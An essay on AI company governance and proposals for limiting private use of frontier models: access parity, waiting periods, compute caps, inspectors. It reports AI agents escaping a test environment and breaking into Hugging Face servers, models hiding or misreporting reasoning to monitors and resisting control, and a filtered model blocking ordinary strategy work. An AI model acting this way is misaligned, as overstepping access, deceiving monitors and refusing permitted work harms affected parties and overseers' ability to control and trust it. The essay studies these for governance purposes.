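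The two accounts of the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) agree on very little. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled or how.

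Korbak says he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had earlier co-written the Apollo Research report on internal deployment, was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

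Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the material and the policy. Both sides could be partly right. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and the rule might be reasonable for trade secrets but too broad for conversations with an evaluator the company had invited. OpenAI has to protect its information, since a rival could learn a lot from what an evaluator sees. But if a company gives no details, its remaining staff have to guess what the policy allows, and cautious people will avoid even some conversations that it permits.

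The researchers say this is already happening, and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. If so, the effect could be large. In the invented example, if each person's chance of telling falls from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 30 people tells falls from 45% to 14%. But fear clearly hasn't silenced everyone, because Mills's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic talked to a journalist only weeks later, though anonymously. Dismissal didn't silence the three researchers either, since they published their letter on X under their own names.

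SB 53 might not have helped them even if their account is entirely accurate, because METR is a private organisation and not one of the authorities the law names. OpenAI's managers could fix part of the problem themselves by stating exactly what staff may tell an evaluator. Kokotajlo wants companies to go further by publishing their reasons for believing that a system is safe and encouraging employees to criticise that reasoning in public without clearing their comments first. Managers could withdraw a voluntary policy of this kind, so it would be more dependable in a contract or a law.

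### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it may need the staff's support for the decision to last. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Their power to refuse protected him from the board. If AI had been doing most of their work, their threat would have been weaker, and the outcome might have depended on who controlled the AI.

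Anthropic has an unusual structure meant to keep its leaders tied to its mission. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock. The table shows who holds the votes, with details of the founders' share from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

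| Holder | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Seven co-founders, through one shared share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders | Vote on certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, for one class of their stock | No vote, except where the law requires one |

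Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its November share sale and a private sale alongside it (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). According to the filing, buyers will generally be unable to affect any vote. This frees Anthropic from shareholders who might push it to take more risks for profit, but also from those who might object to its leaders' actions.

The Trust is therefore the main formal check on the founders. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg names four: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group still looks chosen for good governance rather than AI safety.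 That criticism is fair if the worry is disobedient AI, but people who have worked in or around government may be well qualified to guard against the misuse of political influence.

The Trust's power is indirect, since it cannot order anyone to stop using a model. The trustees would have to learn what was happening, choose new directors and rely on them to overrule or replace the managers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, one of the four board seats that give the Trust its majority was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, even in a dispute about his own conduct, unless the Trust filled the seat first.

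The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust chose both as directors. But because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

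Several groups could change this arrangement. The trustees choose their own successors, so they could gradually turn the Trust into a different kind of body. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their shared company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, which implies that any four of the seven can decide how the founders vote.

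It is less clear who could remove the Trust's power. loops found no way, under the charter in force before the share sale, to convert the Trust's special stock without the Trust's consent, though the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Mowshowitz reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees would get stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees could protect the Trust by refusing to side with the founders. But managers decide whom to hire and dismiss, and if the company replaced most of its staff with AI, the founders would have far fewer employees to persuade.

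Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' profits against a wider purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company sue to enforce that duty. Judges give directors a lot of freedom in balancing the two, so such a suit would probably succeed only against blatant misconduct. KSL reports that the duty would survive even if someone who did not share the company's mission acquired the Trust's stock.

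### Rules for the models themselves

If AI replaces employees, a developer could train it to refuse what they would have refused. Anthropic has adopted this idea in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how its models should behave. The constitution forbids Claude, even at Anthropic's request, to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. According to the document, past power grabs needed "many hands", and Claude should think of itself as one of them. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether those gaining it use a fair process, remain answerable to courts or voters, and act openly.

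OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says nobody should use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. The two documents partly overlap here, but the Model Spec is less specific about who might be seizing power.

These rules make it harder for a company to order a standard model to help with an obvious coup. But a published rule only describes how the developer wants a model to behave. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face, yet they did so to get information for a task. The test about acting openly is also hard for a model to apply when it sees only one small part of a plan at a time. It might draft an amendment, summarise an official's speeches and estimate a rival's costs without any sign that the requests belong together.

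The rules also may not cover the models that matter most for this risk. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. If the ordinary model refused a request, an executive could ask to use one of the helpful-only versions that companies keep for research.

Each company can rewrite its own rules and train the next model on the new version. If it edits a published document, customers and journalists can compare the old and new versions, but they cannot see a change to an internal model. Governments can also press for changes. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon showed how much a developer can lose by insisting on limits in its government contracts. Forethought sees such contracts as a useful check because a government cannot change their terms on its own.

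Forethought proposes that no one at an AI company, including the chief executive, should be able to use an unrestricted model without other people's approval, and that separate teams should control different stages of training even after AI could run them all. It acknowledges that a determined leader might remove these safeguards, but thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. The safeguards would also slow research, so a company racing its rivals would be tempted to drop them. The company would have to adopt them while it still needed enough of its staff for their objections to matter.

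## Proposals to give outsiders the same models

Outsiders would have less to fear from a developer's private use of AI if they had the same models. Some proposals would push companies to release their models sooner, and others would give selected outsiders access before release.

### Patel's release rule

Amodei's proposed waiting period would start when a developer finishes training a model. Patel's would start on the day the public gets the model, and no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days.

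Under Patel's proposal, a company could still take time to add safeguards, and could keep a model private indefinitely if it didn't use that model to build the next one. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, the version with more safeguards, had also been available to the public. Fable came out on 9 June 2026, so Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September, 90 days later and more than six months after most of its staff first had a model of that class.

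Research would continue in the meantime with older models. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days costs the company

lost progress = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The result is in days of work at the faster pace. The table works it out for 90 days.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Progress lost in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 18 days |
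| 2 times | 45 days |
| 3 times | 60 days |

The rule would therefore have little downside while each model is only slightly more useful than the last. The downside would be large if AI research began to accelerate sharply, which is when outsiders would most need the time.

Patel's rule mainly targets the third premise, that using a private model makes the lead grow. It also weakens the second, because a company could no longer keep its best model exclusive if it wanted to use it for research. But it barely affects the fourth premise, about turning a lead into power. It covers only the building of a successor, so a developer's lobbyists and lawyers could use an unreleased model from the first day. A similar rule that Brinton proposed a week earlier has the same gap, because it would limit companies to publicly released models only for internal research and development. To close the gap, a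 law would have to cover all internal use except safety testing and preparing a release.

Preparing a release currently takes effort away from research. Under Patel's rule, each week a company delayed releasing a model would also delay its own use of the model in research by a week. This would give the company a strong reason not to hoard the model, but also a strong reason to rush its safety tests.

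Patel offers his rule as an amendment to the legislation Amodei wants, so a regulator would presumably enforce it. Anyone can check when a model went on sale, but checking that nobody used it to write training code before day 90 would require access to the company's records.

A developer could also comply in name only by releasing a weakened version. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, but according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, it routes queries about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Patel would also allow refusals on frontier AI research, so a company could comply by releasing a model that refuses the work that extends its lead. It could also set a price that few customers can pay, or release a model and spend the next 90 days improving its private copy. A regulator would have to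 decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

Patel's rule would also give the government a new power to restrain a company's internal use of its models. The export order of June 2026 left Anthropic's American staff free to use Fable and Mythos. Under the rule, an order that kept a model from the public would also stop the company from using it to build the next one. Officials have tried to limit releases more than once. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had earlier asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. An administration could abuse this power to hold back a company it disliked.

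### Howard's rule for the leader

The day after Fable's release, Jeremy Howard proposed a rule that would bind only one company at a time. In the version Willison reproduces, the lab with the top-ranked model must agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing, and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

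He does not want AI self-improvement to slow down and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". He argued that a company that calls for a slowdown while holding the best model should prevent its own staff from using that model to push ahead, whereas Anthropic had allowed its staff to do so.

The frontier would probably keep advancing under Howard's rule, perhaps quickly. OpenAI could use Anthropic's best model to build a better one, and Anthropic could then use OpenAI's new model to retake the lead. The rule would prevent one company from building on a lead that nobody else can use, so it fits Howard's aim of spreading power better than the aim of slowing progress. Like Patel's rule, it targets the third premise, but it is stricter on the leader, which could not use its top model for frontier research until someone else overtook it.

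Howard doesn't say who would enforce the agreement. The leading company would have little reason to sign, since it would pay to train the best model and then give its rivals the main research benefit. It could also avoid the rule by making sure it ranked second. If the ranking covered only public models, it could keep its strongest one private, and if the ranking relied on benchmarks, it could tune a model to score slightly worse. Ties would be a problem even if companies were honest, as when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index in November. The rule could work only if an independent body ranked the companies' internal models as well as their public ones.

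### Kokotajlo's case for publicity

In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo proposes letting a developer keep using its private model but making it hard to do so in secret. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and then wants commitments and rules that would expose anyone who broke the promise. Once a company's models reached certain scores, the company would have to publish its best internal results on every capability that matters. It would also maintain a public safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering people, and invite comments on it.

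Kokotajlo's most ambitious measure is to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model the company still uses internally. They would look for flaws in the models and study how to align them. They would be heavily monitored and would not get the parameters. Kokotajlo estimates that his measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to these problems. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

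Kokotajlo's measures bear on the fifth premise, that checks respond too slowly, because they would help others detect what is happening sooner. That may not be enough, since in the hypothetical opening case earlier warning did not help because the regulator still needed nine months to act. Publicity might also shorten the regulator's delay if it led legislators to prepare before a crisis, but the measures don't guarantee this.

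He would begin with voluntary commitments and add regulation or executive orders. The measures could support each other, since researchers with access could rerun the published tests and expose a false score. A company could still comply in name only by stopping just below the score that triggers publication, or by reporting only benchmarks that make its progress look ordinary. It might admit ten thousand researchers but limit each to a few queries a day, or choose people unlikely to criticise it. Heavy monitoring has another drawback, because the company could see what its critics were investigating before they published.

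Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* goes further and asks companies to share more of the science behind their models. It points out that this used to be normal. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing power and data affect capability. However, a training method is far more useful to a competitor than a test score, so publishing methods would help rivals catch up sooner, including rivals that nobody wants to help. The scores and the safety case would provide most of the public benefit Kokotajlo wants while revealing much less.

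### Access for people who check the companies

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, argues for "model access parity" between a developer's staff and outsiders trying to make AI go well. Its long list of outsiders includes auditors, safety researchers, forecasters, academic laboratories, grantmakers and groups that defend against cyberattacks or disease. The list leaves out the general public and trailing AI companies, and includes governments only as a possible addition. The post argues that equal access might help these organisations more than a tenfold increase in staff.

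Its author put the chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale at perhaps 10%. As a practical test, the author suggested asking whether the campaign group PauseAI UK could use Claude 6. Companies have since put stronger models on sale, so Mythos-level models were not the last. But the author also thought it more likely than not that companies would not widely release superhuman AI researchers until they had reached superintelligence.

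Access parity would weaken the first premise for the chosen groups, because their models would no longer be worse than the developer's. It would also weaken the fifth, because those groups could work faster. But nobody is obliged to grant it. A company could pick friendly organisations, or delay each request until its own staff had moved on to a better model. An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to soften its criticism. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether evaluators should disclose what special access they have. One thought secrecy would spare companies many similar requests, and another replied that companies could very easily refuse them.

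Access may also narrow inside the company, as Forethought predicts. One commenter warns that this could leave the leading developer's safety staff without its best model. Technical work that made access safe for outsiders, such as better ways to stop misuse and leaks, would also help those employees. The same commenter thinks that giving outsiders access would add little risk if there were, say, one outsider for every five employees with access.

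### Studying a model and working with it

People who ask for "access" to a model may want to study it or use it for their own work. To study it, they may need to retrain it, look at its internal workings and test it without safeguards. For their own work, they mostly need to run it a lot, at a price they can afford, without refusals on the subjects involved.

The comments under *Model access for third-parties* give two examples of outside access. OpenAI let METR test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails before its release. That access may have allowed METR to study the model but not to use it to speed up its own research. A researcher at Forethought had the same access to Fable as any other customer and found that it often blocked ordinary work on strategy.

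In the invented consultation, the developer's private model added more than 14 weeks to the officials' reading. If the officials had been able to use the same model for their own work, and it had sped up their reading as much as it sped up the developer's drafting, they would have got all of that time back. If they had only been allowed to study the model, they might have known to expect many more comments, but they would have had no help reading them.

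The three-person advocacy group would gain less. With the private model it could prepare 480 points instead of 192, which would remove the advantage the developer gets from the model. But the developer would still have ten times as many points, because it has the money for ten times the staff.

For the timing condition, access for study mainly shortens detection, and access for use mainly shortens the response. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would get access for study. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) also proposes access of this kind, by requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small one trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers could examine the small model freely and apply their findings to the large one. This is a cheap and fairly safe way to support research, but it would not give anyone the large model's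 abilities. The requirement also covers only laboratories that release frontier models, so a company that kept its best model private would not have to publish a small version of it.

Access for use is harder to get because it takes up chips that the company could use itself and helps people whose work the company may dislike. The post suggests that philanthropists could pay for outsiders' use if developers charged no markup. That would cover the cost, but a company would still have to sell its best model to a group campaigning to regulate it.

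### Sharing among institutions that check each other

Forethought proposes deciding access separately for each AI capability. It is concerned both that a small group will have powerful AI to itself and that dangerous AI will reach terrorists or hostile states. It therefore suggests sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies that have different interests, and letting more than one of them monitor how those capabilities are used.

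| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its development and use |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

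The proposal in the last row matters most for political influence, because a developer would find it harder to outmanoeuvre a regulator or a party that could ask the same model what the developer was likely to do next. It also addresses the fourth premise more directly than the other proposals do, since it would spread the ability to plan as well as knowledge of what the company has.

Forethought's proposal also addresses the danger that officials will gain access to a developer's private models and then protect its lead. CAISI, the agency that tests models before release, answers to the president. Forethought wants both the executive and the legislature to have access, and from January different parties will control the two branches. Each party would then have a reason to object if the other used a private model for its own campaigns.

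Forethought proposes that governments require this access through their contracts with AI companies, as well as through regulation and legislation. But the executive branch usually signs the contracts, so a president who wanted exclusive access could leave out the terms that give Congress access.

A company may also be unable to share one capability while withholding another. The same model can plan campaigns, find software flaws and write training code, so separating these abilities depends on filters like Fable's, which also block harmless requests. A company could exploit this by giving the opposition party a heavily filtered model and calling it equal access. It could also give legislators an account with a very low usage limit, or offer access to a committee with no staff able to use it.

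Forethought points out that blocking everyone from using a capability also carries a risk, because if the guardrails failed, the one person who got past them would have exclusive access.

### Attackers, foreign rivals and careless developers

The main objection to all of these proposals is that wider access also helps the wrong people. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei making a version of this objection about open-weight models, warning of cyberattacks, biological attacks, authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, and large-scale distillation. A public model that its developer can monitor and switch off is less risky than an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, but it still poses these dangers.

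AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written while Fable was unavailable, favours release, though it accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because releasing models in small steps teaches people about the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. A long delay followed by a sudden jump in capabilities could leave everyone less ready. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar case for defenders in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

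The AI Futures Project thinks biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but easier to block with refusals that don't hinder defenders. This is a stronger argument for strict biology filters in a released model than for keeping the whole model private.

The AI Futures Project worries most that other companies would use a public model to speed up their own AI research, or train on its output. A careless developer could catch up this way, and so could a foreign developer not bound by an American waiting period. If a new model doubled the pace of research, Patel's 90-day waiting period would set an American leader back by 45 days of progress, or about half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap behind the best public models in early December. That estimate excludes anything Kimi's Chinese developer learned from the released model. Brinton thinks the United States could keep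 its lead under such a rule. Making the public model refuse to help with frontier AI research would reduce the risk, but it would also keep honest outsiders from using the model for that work.

The proposals carry different levels of risk. Patel's and Howard's would give far more people access to a model than a programme for a few dozen auditors would, and Kokotajlo's, which would cover ten thousand monitored researchers, falls in between. But the safer options bring fewer benefits. The AI Futures Project guesses that releasing a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, partly because the public never sees what the model can do.

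### Is a model unsafe to release also unsafe to use?

Patel replies that a company that can't trust its model with the public should trust it even less to build the next one, because the problems it must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before using a model to build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch many agents poisoning the training data. AdamYedidia likewise argues that developers should take lower-stakes risks before higher-stakes ones.

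This works well against a company that fears its model will disobey. A disobedient model can do more damage with access to training code than in a customer's chat window, and its faults may pass to its successors, so a company with such a model has little excuse for using it to build a stronger one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests before a release do not catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills had this kind of fear, and described models that hid their reasoning or misreported it to monitors, and that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

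But a model can also be unsafe to release because it follows instructions from people who mean harm, and that danger depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and one in ten million wants to build a weapon. Those ten people each try 1,000 prompts, and the safeguards fail once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. If the company instead limits the model, with the same safeguards, to 5,000 employees, and they are no more likely than the public to want to build a weapon, the chance that even one of them wants to is 1 in 2,000.

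Trained hospital staff can use morphine responsibly under supervision, even though selling it to everyone would be reckless. An AI company can likewise control internal use of a model that would be reckless to release, by vetting its employees, recording every session, limiting what agents can reach and requiring two people to approve a training run. Stopping millions of strangers from misusing an obedient model after release is a separate task, and a company could fail at it while supervising its own agents well.

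Companies may not supervise their agents well in practice. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so keeping those models inside a company did not keep them under control. A developer that defends itself by saying internal controls could be tighter than public ones should have to show that its own controls work.

AdamYedidia, who found most of Patel's essay very convincing, doubts that 90 days of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe for building its successor. There is good reason for this doubt, because Patel's own rule allows the public version to refuse frontier AI research. If that version refuses, the public will never see how the model behaves during such research. The 90 days would give some evidence about the model's honesty and safeguards, but very little about whether it would tamper with a training run.

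Patel's case is stronger where the worry is concentrated power. A perfectly obedient, well-supervised model could be too dangerous to sell to everyone but quite safe for a company to use, in the sense that it would do what the company's managers wanted. The managers would then have a very powerful model that nobody outside could match. If a full release is too dangerous, the company could still give the same model to auditors, officials from both parties and people who defend critical systems, for use in their own work. A company that refused even that would need a better reason than the risk of misuse by strangers.

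## Proposals to slow and inspect private use

Outsiders could also keep up with a developer if rules slowed it down or let them see what it was doing. In the timing condition, slowing the developer lengthens *P*, the time it needs to gain power. Inspection shortens *D*, the time others need to notice, and a legal power to step in shortens *A*, the time they need to act.

Many of the people asking for such rules work at the companies the rules would bind. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Within days it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow development,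 so people who disagreed about a slowdown could still sign it.

Pacing means choosing how fast AI develops, which need not involve stopping. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how it would work, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. Amodei answered part of that complaint on 30 November, when he set out five principles for a law. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI can become relative to people, which would rise only as developers proved that their safeguards worked. But Parekh points out that they propose no waiting period and name nobody to enforce the limits. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal there were still no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the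 White House.

### Amodei's five principles

The table draws on passages that Lifland quotes and on Parekh's summary. The last column covers the case of a developer that wants to use an unreleased model for lobbying.

| Principle | What the law would do | Would it limit the lobbying? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents | No |
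| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public | Only if officials treated it as such a risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent assessors roughly an employee's access, to check that safety practices work as described | No, but they might notice it |
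| Speed limit | Impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve future models | No |
| Pacing the frontier | Let an agency block models that reach certain capabilities without matching gains in safety and security | Only if the model failed on safety or security |

Existing state laws let a developer hold back its public report on a model until release. Requiring developers to assess a model when staff start using it would close this large gap. Regulators would also learn roughly when internal deployment began. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of the risks from automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Officials could learn from such tests how much a private model speeds up its developer's work.

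Neither the assessments nor the tests cover political influence. A policy team that used a private model to fight a new regulation would have nothing to report, as long as the model was secure and followed instructions.

Parekh says the power to block training is close to a "license to train" and thinks it is the essay's most far-reaching idea. It is also the only part of the plan that could keep a model from a company's lobbyists, because nobody can use a model that the company is barred from training or deploying. But the better a developer is at making its models safe and obedient, the more easily it would get permission. An agency applying Amodei's test would have no reason to block a well-guarded model that would do exactly what the company's executives wanted.

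Amodei's plan would let states add their own rules on political use, because he wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### What a waiting period would buy

Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without people understanding or intervening. He would still allow developers to use AI to filter training data and make their chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. He would use a waiting period to separate the two. During the wait, researchers could study the new model while still using the old one for their work.

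Lifland has estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Measure | Main assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, at one company | The company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

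Each figure is the median of a wide range of outcomes, and Lifland calls the assumption in the top row generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to improve its model in many steps, each too small to trigger the waiting period. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period.

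The delay is longer for white-collar work because an older model is a greater handicap when progress is fast. A company that obeyed a 90-day wait would be roughly where outsiders with three-month-old AI were in the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, although the wait would also slow that forecast's whole timeline.

A two-month delay would not by itself let the checks catch up. In the hypothetical starting case, the company needed five months to gain the power it wanted, and the regulator needed 13 to stop it. If the company had to build a better model first, a 90-day wait might raise its five months to eight, still short of the regulator's 13. But if the regulator needed only seven months, the same wait would let it act one month before the company gained that power instead of two months after.

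The wait would change nothing if the company's existing model was already good enough, because its lobbyists could use the model on the day it was finished. Rivals would also gain little, since they would have to observe the same wait.

A longer delay would have more effect. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests six months as a stopgap, or a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026. Patel's amendment would add a further benefit by letting the public use the model throughout the wait.

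### Capping the computing power for research

A government could instead limit how much of its computing power a developer uses to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would start by making this use visible. The developer would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and on which model. It would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them.

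In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company begins by spending 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on customers. After the proposed change, research gets 19% and customers get 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

A formula used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a sense of why a cap might do more than a short wait:

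pace of research = *H*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*H* and *C* are research labour and computing power, as in the earlier formula, which this one resembles when ρ is zero. If a cap cuts *C* from 64% of a company's chips to 15% and *H* stays the same, research slows to about 52% of its previous pace. If a waiting period keeps the company from using a new model that would have doubled *H*, research runs at about 68% of the pace it could have reached. The cap takes effect at once, however good the new model is. It would probably slow research more than the formula's estimate, because AI researchers also run on chips and fewer of them could run under the cap.

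Tadepalli uses the formula to dispute METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that AI's own share of the speed-up is then less than half. If that is right, limits on chips would slow research more than METR's figure implies. But the argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders have not seen the company's full record of what it did.

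In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, to combine the immediate slowdown from a cap with the longer-term benefits of a waiting period.

Checking either rule would be hard. A company could obey a waiting period on the chips that auditors monitor and break it on others, so Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing a wait also requires a full account of the company's computing. Dean and Larsen (2026) write in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that, with extra precautions, auditors could keep their error to about 6% even against a company that was trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's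 chips, a developer with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than the law allowed.

A cap would not stop political use, which needs very few chips. But an auditor who could search the underlying log by user could see whether the government relations department had been running an unreleased model, which the published totals would not show.

### Where the computing power would go

Slowing capabilities research frees up chips, which the company could give to customers or to its safety researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In one version of Gan's economic model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving chips from customers to safety research lowers this to 51%, within one percentage point of the best result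 among the tested rules that also cut capabilities research.

If the only aim is to prevent a catastrophe, it makes little difference in Gan's baseline whether the chips come from research or from customers, but the choice strongly affects the model access gap. If customers give up the chips, the company still gets new capabilities on the same dates, while everyone outside has less AI to work with. A government worried about a private lead should therefore want the chips to come from research.

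Amodei considered limits on research computing in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Westover thinks thresholds would make a company slow down too late. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to let work continue. Westover adds that if a company could lose permission to use a model after a bad result, it would have less reason to release the model or try it on tasks where it might misbehave. The public would then know less about what the best models could do.

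### What inspectors can find out

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer and has roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei wants these evaluators to report incidents, check that the developer keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has since begun working with such evaluators.

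METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, gives an idea of what inspections might reveal. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

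Access helped METR assess Anthropic's monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR has also found gaps in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

The review also shows how hard it is for an inspector to reach a firm conclusion. METR could say that Anthropic's case was weak, but it could not establish whether the models were safe or dangerous. METR also did not publish its judgement about the situation in July until late October. That three-month delay is longer than the proposed waiting period, although evaluators who stayed on site could probably raise an alarm much sooner.

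METR examined misalignment, meaning whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes, so its conclusion does not cover how executives might use obedient models for political ends. An evaluator with an employee's access would also miss much of what ordinary employees miss. In the hypothetical case of a secret campaign known to five people, a safety researcher would not normally hear about it, and neither would an evaluator with the same access. To find it, evaluators would need the right to read the logs of the legal, policy and executive teams, and a mandate to look for misuse of political influence.

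Evaluators would also need some independence from the developer. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's November study of its research speed and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR's criticism of the risk report shows that an evaluator chosen by the company can still be blunt, but a developer that disliked the criticism could choose someone else next time. A law could prevent that by having a regulator appoint the evaluators and letting them report to the regulator without the company's permission.

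### Apollo's rules for internal use

The Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues deals more directly with how staff use a model. It recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment by testing a model for hidden goals and adding controls before employees rely on it. It also recommends that each company write an internal usage policy specifying who may use which system and for what purposes.

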